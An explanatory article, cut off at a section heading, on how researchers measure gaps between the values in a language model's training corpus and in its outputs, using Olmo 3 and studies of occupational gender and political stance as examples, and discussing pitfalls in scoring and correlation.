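# When a language model's values differ from its training text: defect or intended correction

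## What a mismatch between a model and its training text is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the very large body of text on which its developer trains it, and it also picks up attitudes and associations that run through that text. A few developers now publish their corpora in full, so researchers can measure the values expressed in the corpus and compare them with those expressed in the model's writing. The two sometimes differ, and it is usually harder to determine whether a mismatch is a defect or a correction the developer intended than to measure how large it is.

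### How a corpus becomes a model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the training text along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how the team built the corpus. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and anything not in English, which cut the total by about 85 per cent to 38.7 billion. Deleting duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then used one classifier to sort these documents into 24 topics and another to score their quality, trained mainly on question-and-answer and chat collections as examples of good text.

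To decide how much of each topic to use, the team next trained many tiny models on different blends and chose a blend based on how the models did on a set of test tasks. The chosen blend had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. The team could also include better pages more than once. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the worst 40 per cent of a topic is dropped and the best 5 per cent appears seven times. The finished corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages.

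Few of these steps are meant to change the values expressed in the corpus, but any of them could, since pages about software and pages about religion presumably express different mixes of attitudes. So before training begins, the corpus already differs from the web, and even more from the world, partly because of the developer's choices.

Pretraining, the first stage, uses this text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody marks which statements are true or which attitudes are decent. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, a model that predicts well will give "she" a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks.

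Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the Olmo 3 models, this takes three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers. In direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is rewarded for answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Post-training takes much less time than training the base model. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team spent about 47 days on the base model and nine on post-training. But post-training works directly on how the model answers people, so it can change the values the model expresses more than its short duration would suggest.

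The two stages overlap a little. Late in the base model's training, the Olmo team mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for post-training, so even the base model has trained on some assistant-like text.

### What a value audit reports

A value audit measures the values or opinions that a collection of texts expresses. The collection can be a sample of the corpus or a set of the model's answers. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, built an audit that works on both. Their software first extracts propositions from a text and sorts them into observations ("Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems"), evaluations ("Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt") and agendas, which are claims about what people should do. A second program takes any text and any proposition and labels whether the text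 resonates with the proposition, contradicts it, or does neither. The result is a list of propositions, each with the share of texts that resonate with it and the share that contradict it.

They tried it on interviews with mothers in India about why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum (the thick first breast milk) or cow's milk, with 25 documents for each choice. The documents explaining the choice of cow's milk supported the proposition that colostrum is dirty, and those explaining the choice of colostrum contradicted it. Both sets supported the proposition that cow's milk is clean.

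Suppose that a corpus consisted largely of texts like the first set, and that a model trained on it told users colostrum is good for babies. An auditor would find a large gap between corpus and model, but hardly anyone would want the developer to close it. That judgement depends on medical knowledge and on what the model is for, because the percentages don't show whether a gap should be closed. They could be exactly the same for a different corpus and proposition where the developer should close the gap.

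Friedman and colleagues ask readers to treat the extracted values as plausible implications of a text, and they warn against using the method to judge authors morally. They also note that models do not hold values in the psychological sense. An auditor who writes that a model "supports" a policy is describing a regularity in its output.

### Two gaps and three ways to read them

The first case is *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), which studied gender and occupation in OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the same institute, and in its training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's texts featured women even less often than the corpus does, but for most occupations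 the post-trained versions' texts featured them more often than the corpus does.

Something similar happens in the newer family, Olmo 3. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the model for short narratives about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender. The odds of a female character rose with each step of post-training, ending at 3.14 times those of the base model. (If the base model wrote a woman half the time for a given profile, odds 3.14 times as high would mean a woman about three times in four.) The fine-tuning examples don't contain enough women to explain the rise. Female words outnumber male words there by only 7.7 per cent, and mentions of the 15 occupations lean male.

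One possibility is that the extra share of women is a fault, a side effect that nobody wanted. Thaler and colleagues offer a hint of how it could happen. In the preference data for OLMo 7B, the rejected answers leaned more heavily male than the accepted ones (an average imbalance of 20.4 per cent against 12.8). Training that pushes a model away from rejected answers may also push it away from male characters, even if whoever assembled the pairs never thought about gender.

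The mismatch can instead be an intended correction. A developer who knows that web text under-represents women at work may decide that an assistant's stories should not do the same, set a target, and train the model toward it.

The extra share may instead reflect the developer's own preferences. The people who wrote the guidelines or picked the better answers may have liked such stories more, without anyone setting a target. This reading can overlap with the previous one, since a target is also somebody's preference. In practice, the difference is that outsiders can dispute a stated target and check the model against it.

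In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found the same puzzle in ten models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. They asked for 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. In 35 occupations, at least 80 per cent of the main characters were women; in only five were at least 80 per cent men. They suspect post-training, and mention deliberate mitigation, an emergent effect and overcorrection as possible explanations. They do not choose among these, and could not have done so from story counts alone. Overcorrection would be both an intended correction and a defect, because the developer meant to change the model's output but changed it too much.

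The second case is about policy, and here an invented example is easier to follow. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, score a corpus on a policy by taking the documents that support it, subtracting those that oppose it, and dividing by the total of the two. The score runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). They score a model on a similar scale by asking it, over and over and in many wordings, whether it agrees with statements from voting-advice websites, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Imagine a corpus with 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against. Its score is (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5. Imagine that the model trained on it scores 0.1. (In the models that Ceron and colleagues examined, the two scores mostly moved together, so a gap like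 this would be a departure from the usual pattern.)

The 0.1 could be a fault. A model that agrees with one wording of a statement and rejects a paraphrase of it will average near zero because it is inconsistent, not because it is moderate. The 0.1 could also be a correction, if the developer decided that an assistant used by millions of people should not try to sway them on contested political questions, wrote that down, and trained the model to follow it. Or the people who rated the answers may have thought the welfare state was already large enough and scored the answers accordingly.

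The score is 0.1 in all of these cases, so it can't show how the gap came about. Evidence for that has to come from the versions of the model saved between training stages, the post-training data, or whatever the developer wrote down beforehand. Even the post-training data may not be enough. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) held a set of preference data fixed and changed only the training algorithm, and the models ended up expressing different values. A gap can therefore depend on a technical choice made without values in mind.

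Comparing the model with the world instead of the corpus gives a second measurement, but it doesn't settle whether a mismatch is a defect or an intended correction. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) compares ten models with official occupation statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. It separates whether a model matches the workforce as it is from whether it matches an ideal of how occupations should divide between men and women. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Gadhia and colleagues likewise use American labour statistics as a reference point but say they do not regard them as a target for models. Someone still has to choose whether the model ought to match the corpus, the world, the opinions of some population, or a stated ideal.

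### "Alignment" and "bias"

Two common words make this subject harder to read about than it needs to be.

The first is "alignment", which sometimes means agreement between a model and its corpus, and sometimes means post-training or its goal of bringing a model's behaviour into line with human wishes. Ceron and colleagues use it both ways in one paper, writing of "the alignment between data composition and model output" and elsewhere of alignment techniques that developers apply afterwards. Thaler and colleagues also use both senses. They describe a base model whose proportions align with its data, but in their title "alignment" is the name of a later stage. Bhatia and colleagues mean something nearer the second sense, the values that a model comes to express during post-training.

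In the job case, the two senses of "alignment" conflict. Post-training, which is alignment in one sense, moved OLMo 7B away from the proportions in its corpus and so reduced its alignment in the other sense. A sentence such as "alignment weakened as alignment proceeded" could be true but would confuse readers. It helps to ask each time what is supposed to agree with what, or to replace the word with "agreement with the corpus" or "post-training".

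"Bias" is trickier because, although statisticians can use it neutrally for any systematic deviation, most readers take it to mean that something is wrong and needs fixing. Even a numerical measure of bias needs a zero point, and choosing one is part of the judgement. Thaler and colleagues score a model's bias as its distance from an even split between men and women. On that scale, the average fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.25 in the final version after post-training. In healthcare support jobs, however, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.37, which corresponds to a split of roughly 87 to 13. Whether that rise is a deterioration depends on whether stories about those jobs should have an even split, an assumption built into the score.

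Ceron and colleagues write "stance" instead of "bias" because people often take "bias" to be something in need of correction. By "stance" they mean consistency in supporting or opposing a topic or policy. The term suits their material but suits the job case less well, because a story about a female carpenter isn't for or against anything. It is simpler there to speak of a share of characters and the gap between two shares.

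Using a neutral word does not commit them to accepting every stance. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined, but they do not recommend balancing the two equally. They argue that full neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document their training data so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source and judge it for themselves.

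## Measuring the gap between corpus and model

To measure a gap, an auditor has to choose some values, score both the corpus and the model's output on them, and compare the scores. A mistake at any step can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### Finding values and scoring texts

Researchers usually take the values from a questionnaire such as the World Values Survey, which covers people's social and political attitudes in many countries. Friedman and colleagues call this top-down analysis. A list drawn up in advance misses whatever its makers didn't think of. The survey includes a question about trust in the World Health Organization, for instance, but can't cover every institution a corpus might discuss. Extracting propositions from the texts themselves, which Friedman and colleagues call the bottom-up step, makes up for this.

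The three types of proposition (observations, evaluations and agendas) come from studying the survey's own questions. An auditor needs all three, since a text can promote a value without stating it. An article that only lists supposed dangers of colostrum strongly implies that mothers shouldn't feed it to their babies, but a search for agendas alone would miss this. People can agree or disagree with propositions of all three types, so the top-down step can use those from the bottom-up step directly.

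The scorer in that step labels a text as resonating with a proposition, contradicting it or neutral. It is a smaller model that Friedman and colleagues trained on 19,804 labelled pairs. Its F1 score was 0.97 on test material from the World Value Corpus, a collection made for this kind of task. (F1 combines how many of a classifier's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, and 1 is perfect.) It scored 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets, which still beat the winners of the 2016 competition for which the tweets were collected. These lower scores are probably a better guide to how the scorer would do on a web corpus, because its training pairs included World Value Corpus material and nothing from the tweet competition.

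To build and test the bottom-up step, three people wrote out the propositions in 512 paragraphs from news articles, academic journals, social media and interviews. The team used 480 of these to train two small language models and held back 32 for testing. Two judges then rated lists of propositions without knowing whether a person or a program had written them, and they guessed which was which no better than chance. That's encouraging, but a test of only 32 paragraphs could easily miss a real difference between people and programs.

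The models also process one paragraph at a time, without the rest of the article or book. This is a serious limit for a pretraining corpus, because a villain's speech in a novel can look like plain advocacy on its own.

Friedman and colleagues leave comparing a model with its own training data to future work. They did analyse comments that they had GPT-4 write on invented news stories. Comments for and against standardized tests in college admissions disagreed about whether the tests are reliable, but both sides wanted admissions to be fair. Because the prompts specified which side to argue, the comments can't show which side GPT-4 would have favoured without instructions.

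### Comparing models and corpora on 32 court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared models with training text using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already turned each case into a survey question with two possible answers and put it to at least 1,500 Americans, so the team could also compare the models with people. One question was whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court decided that they cannot, and 53.6 per cent of respondents agreed (77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats).

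For the corpus scores, the team searched five public corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. For each case, they used a few topic terms and the names of the two parties as keywords. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about executions, they searched for "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees".

The study kept only documents of less than about 4,000 words, because the scoring model could not take longer ones. In Dolma, this left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. For *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, which concerned religion and adoption by gay couples, 113 documents matched the keywords and 59 were short enough. The matching documents averaged 11,111 words, and those kept averaged 1,346. The limit presumably excluded long documents such as full court opinions. If those tend to take a different view from blog posts and news stories, the limit biases the corpus score.

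Meta's Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated. The team averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1, so they could compare it with the share of people or of model answers that sided with the Court.

To check the model's ratings, human annotators labelled a sample of the documents (80 according to the paper's main text, 60 according to its appendix). Their labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's, where 1 means an identical ordering. On 20 documents, the rank correlation between two human annotators was 0.76.

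Other recent studies have found similar agreement between models and people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average score from a panel of model judges and the average human rating. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), on reporting of the war in Ukraine, instead uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.77 between two people, and 0.62 and 0.58 between each person and the model. So 0.68 is an ordinary result for this kind of work, though many individual documents could still be labeled wrongly.

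To score the models, Xu and colleagues asked each of eight post-trained models the survey questions in three formats: choosing a letter, repeating the preferred option word for word, and saying yes or no to whether option 1 is better than option 2. They put the options in both orders and collected five answers for each combination of format and order, or 30 answers per case. A model's score for a case is the share of those answers that support the Court.

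Each model and each corpus now had a list of 32 scores. The team compared the lists with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two lists rise and fall together. Dolma's correlation with the two OLMo models trained on it was 0.63 for the Instruct version and 0.57 for the one with supervised fine-tuning only. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in each model's scores that a straight-line relationship with Dolma's scores accounts for. That share is about 40% for the Instruct version and 32% for the other, so more than half of the variation is unexplained in both.

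Most of the models had no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with correlations of 0.48 with Democratic respondents and 0.53 with RedPajama. The difference between the two was not significant under the Williams test, so it doesn't show that the model is closer to the corpus than to the Democrats. Both correlations use the same 32 model scores, so a fluke in those scores affects both, and a test for independent correlations would misjudge how much of the difference is due to chance. The Williams test accounts for this by also using the correlation between RedPajama and the Democrats. For GPT-4o and both OLMo models, the correlations with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR were significantly stronger than those with the human groups.

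Two things could distort this contrast between corpora and people. Ten of the 32 survey questions date from 2010, so some of the distance between the models and the public may come from changes in opinion since then. Also, Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models in the study, scored the documents. If it tends to rate documents as agreeing with its own answers, the corpus scores will shift towards those answers and raise the correlation. The check against human labels makes a large effect of this kind less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

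### What a correlation leaves out

Even if the correlation had been a perfect 1, the model might not mirror its corpus. The table gives invented scores for a corpus and two models on five policies, from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour).

| Policy | Corpus | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger welfare state | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| More environmental protection | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
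| Open foreign policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Tougher policing | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Correlation with the corpus | | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance from the corpus | | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Model A's stances are three times as strong as the corpus's. On the welfare state, the corpus has 65 documents in favour for every 35 against, while the model gives 95 answers in favour for every 5 against. Model B's scores are all 0.35 lower than the corpus's, so it opposes all five policies, including the three that the corpus supports. Both models' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the corpus's.

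The formula shows why. For two lists of scores x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If y is always 3x, each y is three times as far from the average y as the matching x is from the average x. The top of the fraction becomes 3Σ(x − x̄)². The bottom becomes √[9 × (Σ(x − x̄)²)²], which is also 3Σ(x − x̄)², so r = 1. Subtracting 0.35 from every score doesn't change r, because the average also falls by 0.35 and each score stays the same distance from it.

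Conversely, a low correlation can make a small gap look large. If a corpus scores 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 on three policies and a model scores 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28, the model is never more than 0.04 away from the corpus, but the correlation is −1.

So the 0.63 for OLMo means the model tends to side with the Court more often in cases where Dolma's documents do so more strongly. It doesn't measure whether the model's positions are as strong as the corpus's, or even on the same side. To measure that, an auditor should also report the average distance between the scores and the slope of their best-fit line, which is 3 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

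The distance between two scores is only meaningful if both are on the same scale. If every document gives the Court mild support, 4 out of 5, a linear conversion to the 0-to-1 scale gives the corpus a score of 0.75. A model with an equally mild preference might pick the Court's side in all 30 answers and score 1. The gap of 0.25 would then come from the conversion. Correlation is less sensitive to this problem, which is a fair reason to use it, as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of distance.

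Correlation also can't identify the corpus a model learned from. Six of the eight models that Xu and colleagues tested had significant correlations with all three of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. The six include GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is unknown, and the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma. Xu and colleagues suggest that the corpora have similar political leanings. This is likely, because Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between the political stances of four pretraining corpora. When corpora are that similar, a model that correlates with one will probably correlate with the others, whichever it was trained on.

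### Misreading the corpus

It is easy to mistake a text that reports a view for one that supports it. Xu and colleagues illustrate their scoring prompt with a news story that describes gun owners' fears, quotes Barack Obama's promise not to take their guns away, and mentions that gun sales rose after his speeches. The scoring model has to rate how much the story supports the opinion that state and local governments should be able to ban handguns. Nearly everything in the story is about what people other than the writer think or do, so it's hard to say what the right score is.

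Some definitions of stance deliberately include quotations. Under the instructions in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025), an article counts as supportive partly when it emphasizes quotations in support of an issue. This makes sense for news, where choosing whom to quote is one way to take a side. But an auditor who uses that definition is measuring something other than the writer's stated opinion.

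The mistake of counting a quoted claim as an endorsed one is clearest when a writer quotes the claim to rebut it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows language models classifying such text as hateful or false because of the words it quotes. The same mistake could distort an audit. For example, a corpus with 40 documents that support a claim and 60 that oppose it would have a score of (40 − 60) / 100, or −0.2. If 30 of the opposing documents quote the claim before answering it, and the scorer counts those as support, the score becomes (70 − 30) / 100, or 0.4. A model whose answers matched the corpus exactly would then appear to have a gap of 0.6.

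Auditors can reduce this error. In the same 2024 paper, models made fewer mistakes when the prompt explained the distinction and gave examples, and they caught only slightly less of the text that really was hateful or false. Friedman and colleagues' extraction step records whether the author or someone else in the text holds each proposition. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) uses a judge model to separate the author's own opinions from facts and other people's views, sentence by sentence.

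An auditor who wants to know what a corpus endorses should exclude views it only reports, but one who wants to predict what a model will learn from the corpus may need to count them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on invented documents with clear warnings that the contents were false. The models could recognize the documents as false when asked, but the training still made them more likely to treat the claims as true. The experiments planted factual claims rather than values, and did so after pretraining, so the results may not apply to values learned in pretraining.

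Scoring models can also label too many texts neutral. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small open models 280 tweets about abortion, of which human annotators had labelled 67.5 per cent as opposed, 16.4 per cent as in favour and the rest as neither. With a plain prompt, one model labelled 27.9 per cent as opposed and the other two each labelled 43.9 per cent. With other prompts, the closest any model came to the human figure was 53.9 per cent.

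In an audit, this would make the corpus look milder than it is. Leaving out the neutral tweets, the true score on opposition to abortion is (67.5 − 16.4) / 83.9, or 0.61. If a scorer found only 27.9 per cent opposed but still 16.4 per cent in favour, the score would be 0.26. A model trained on such text would then seem to amplify its stance even if it reproduced that stance faithfully. Kotte tested only one political topic, and larger scorers may do better. The best of 13 models in *IssueBench* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, made most of its errors between neighbouring degrees of support and almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

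Checking that a scorer gets the right total isn't enough, because its errors can cancel out. One of Kotte's models labelled exactly 43 per cent of a set of tweets as hate speech, which was the true share, but it missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 per cent of the others. On a corpus with a different share of hateful text, these errors would not cancel out.

The measuring method can reverse a finding. Bo Chen (2026), in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse*, tested whether 41 public figures used more emphatic language in interviews where they were more negative, once with a language model's labels and once by counting keywords in the same transcripts. For 49 per cent of these people, one method found a positive relationship and the other a negative one. Many of those with conflicting results had only four or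 five interviews, which makes any correlation unstable, but the methods also gave opposite answers for the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who had 17.

Auditors usually measure a corpus and a model differently, which makes the two hard to compare. Xu and colleagues had a model rate the documents in the corpus, but used a two-option survey to measure the model's values. A cleaner design would have the model write articles or essays on each topic and put them through the same scorer as the corpus. The scorer would still make mistakes, but if they were similar for both sets of texts, they would partly cancel when the auditor subtracted one score from the other.

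### Distorting the model's answers

A question with two permitted answers forces a model to take a side, even if it would normally discuss both. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such forced-choice questions. In one spot check, five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 were balanced and took neither side. If a developer has trained its model to be even-handed on contested questions, as in one reading of the earlier welfare-state example, a forced-choice audit could miss the correction and report a stance that users rarely see.

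Researchers disagree about the direction in which survey formats distort measurements of a model's values. Didenko and colleagues review one study in which models' survey answers became close to random after correction for the order and labelling of the options, and another in which models matched human cultures better without fixed options. A third found that results were fairly consistent between the two formats. The most worrying result is a median rank correlation of 0.0367 between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text completions in STONIC, a set of tests that measures the same model's values in several ways. An auditor could therefore learn practically nothing about one from the other. The figure rests on just 14 comparisons, but it is a reason not to treat survey answers as a stand-in for the text that a model writes for its users.

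The order of the options is easier to deal with. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 91.67 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking every question in both orders. However, a model that always picks the first option would then support the Court in 15 of its 30 answers, and its score of 0.5 would look like moderation. An auditor can tell position bias from moderation by looking at the results for each order before averaging them.

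Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-ended answers to its agree-or-disagree questions partly for this reason. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, address it by also asking about the political opposite of each statement. If a model agrees both that a country needs a strong leader who can ignore parliament and that it needs one who answers to parliament, they do not count the model as leaning either way.

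They gave 11 models 89 statements, each in three versions and with ten different lead-ins, and repeated everything three times, which produced 88,110 answers. Both the wording of the prompt and the choice of questionnaire significantly affected the measured leaning. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many earlier studies relied on, made GPT-3.5 look more biased than questions from the World Values Survey did. However, they dropped about a third of the answers because their classifier was not confident enough about the stance, and those may well have included many of the most hedged ones.

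Didenko and colleagues measured the effect of framing on 20 models, using scenarios in which both choices are legitimate. They varied the role that the model had to play, the topic, the language and the amount of randomness in the answers. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, but their absolute scores could move by more than 20 per cent of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, that would be 0.4, which is as large as the whole gap between corpus and model in the welfare-state example. (Their scale measures cultural values rather than policy stances, so the comparison is only rough.)

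A stable ranking is useful for comparing models with each other, because a change of wording that moves every model's score by a similar amount preserves the differences between them. It is of little use for comparing a model with a corpus, because the corpus score doesn't depend on how the model is questioned. If a new wording moves the model's score by 0.4, the gap also changes by 0.4. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open models in 14 languages, also found that prompt wording, language and answer format could all move a model's measured political position.

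Some measurements are steadier. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models about bills, court cases and survey questions. The models gave almost identical answers when the team repeated a prompt, which is not very surprising because the team had set the models' randomness to zero. The other checks are stronger evidence. Answers mostly stayed the same when the team shuffled the options, except in the smallest model, and the main conclusions held when the team stopped telling the models to answer as a voter, judge or legislator. Even so, the team describes a model's ideology as dependent on its role and instructions, with no single underlying position.

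Aldahoul and colleagues also found that models with moderate scores overall often took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. An audit that compares only averages could therefore miss large gaps. Suppose the text in a corpus mildly favours both gun control, a liberal position, and lower taxes, a conservative one, and a model's answers strongly favour both. On a scale from liberal to conservative, both may average near the middle, although the model's stance on each topic is much stronger than the corpus's.

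### Using a stand-in for the corpus

When a developer hasn't released its training text, auditors often use a public corpus that they hope is similar. Xu and colleagues studied eight models, but only the two OLMo models are known to have trained on the corpus they were compared with. The team used RedPajama for the Llama models, C4 for T0, and OSCAR and the Pile for BLOOMZ, and marked all of these as approximations. They had no documented corpus for GPT-4o or Gemma.

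Using a stand-in for a model's training corpus can create a false gap. BLOOMZ's answers had no significant correlation with the three English corpora that correlated with most of the other models. But BLOOMZ is multilingual, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its training text in other languages contains a different mix of political views. If they are right, BLOOMZ was compared with the wrong corpus and may agree quite well with its real one, so an auditor could not conclude from the mismatch that something in training had pushed the model away from its data.

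The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared almost always leaned the same way on a given policy, but on foreign policy and free-market economics some leaned significantly further than others. So for a model trained mostly on English web text, a public corpus used in place of the real training text may be good enough to show that the model has ended up on the opposite side of an issue from that text. It is a poor basis for claiming that the model's stance is somewhat stronger or weaker, because the difference could be between the public corpus and the real one.

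## Finding the training stage that produced the gap

If a gap is an intended correction, someone left out certain documents, wrote example answers with a certain slant, or gave the finished model an instruction in order to change what it would express. A side effect also has a cause, but nobody chose that cause for its effect on the model's values. An auditor who calls a gap a correction should therefore be able to point to the step that produced it. The auditor still may not know why somebody took that step, but finding it rules out some explanations. For instance, if the base model already shows the whole gap, the people who later wrote the example answers can't have caused it.

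The selection of training text is the earliest stage that can produce a gap. A developer can filter out hateful pages on purpose, or filter out badly formatted pages and lose one side of an argument by accident. This gap appears only when an auditor compares the model with the unfiltered web or a public stand-in, because the finished corpus is already filtered. The model then learns from the corpus, which can strengthen or weaken the corpus's tendencies without anyone intervening. Next, example answers and preference judgements teach the model how to respond, and they may carry stances that their makers intended or never noticed. After training, the developer can still change the output with a system instruction, which the model receives before each conversation, or with the settings that control how it picks each word.

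### Political content at each stage of Olmo 3

One way to find where a gap arose is to score both the data and the model at every stage of training. Ceron and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They also scored Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, whose training data doesn't overlap with Olmo's, so that a pattern common to all three models couldn't be due to one corpus alone.

Olmo 3 is pretrained on Dolma 3, a broad web collection that takes up about 90 per cent of the pretraining computation, and then on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more heavily filtered. The fine-tuning examples and preference pairs follow. Ceron and colleagues took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of these datasets and had two language models label every one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They left out the data for the final reinforcement learning stage because it is mostly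 maths and code. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across eight policies, between the stances in the data and those of the model at that stage.

| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right | Correlation with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
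| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The imbalance is far greater in the post-training data, mainly because that data contains almost no right-leaning text. Between Dolma 3 and the fine-tuning examples, the left-leaning share falls by about two fifths and the right-leaning share by about five sixths. The true imbalance may be larger, because when tested on hand-labelled news articles, the classifier found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones but 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

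The totals don't show whether anyone at the Allen Institute wanted the imbalance. Ceron and colleagues also grouped the political documents by topic, and one of the most common topics in the fine-tuning data has keywords including "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful". The documents in that group look like examples of an assistant declining to write something demeaning. If the classifier labels many such answers as left-leaning, part of the imbalance is a by-product of training the model to be polite. This is only a guess, since the team doesn't break the ratio down by topic, and this topic is common among the right-leaning documents too.

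For the correlations, another language model labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral towards each policy. The team then scored each dataset on each policy as (S − O) / (S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. The RefinedWeb sample has 658 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 310 against, which gives a score of 0.36. On law and order, it has 705 in favour and 919 against, which gives −0.13. The models' scores come from their answers to 239 statements, each in 72 wordings, with 30 answers to every wording.

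The base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3. The later checkpoints (versions of the model saved between stages) leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. This suggests that the direction of Olmo 3's political stances was in place before post-training began. The rise from 0.92 to 0.96 is too small to interpret, because each correlation is based on eight policies, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. With eight policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 is below that threshold, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the number of invalid answers it gave.

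The four pretraining corpora also give some idea of what filtering does. Ceron and colleagues describe RefinedWeb and the Pile as the least curated, and conclude from the similarity of all four that curation mostly preserves the direction of a stance. The two more heavily curated corpora have lower ratios of left to right, so filtering may have weakened the left lean a little, but the difference could also come from the corpora's different sources. A proper test would compare the scores of documents that a filter removes with the scores of those it keeps.

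Ceron and colleagues warn that their correlations are "associative rather than causal" and don't establish that changing the data would change the model proportionally. All the datasets lean in the same direction, so the fine-tuned model would have correlated strongly with the fine-tuning examples even if fine-tuning had not changed its stances.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between their models' answers on the court cases and the post-training data. They also cite earlier research in which post-training shifted models' opinions relatively little. The two studies may disagree because they counted different things. A set of example answers probably contains plenty of text about civil rights or the environment but very little about lethal injection, so the score it gives for a single court case would be mostly noise. The missing correlation also doesn't show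 that post-training left the answers unchanged. Examples that teach a model to avoid taking sides could move all of its answers toward the middle without mentioning any of the 32 cases.

### Amplification during learning

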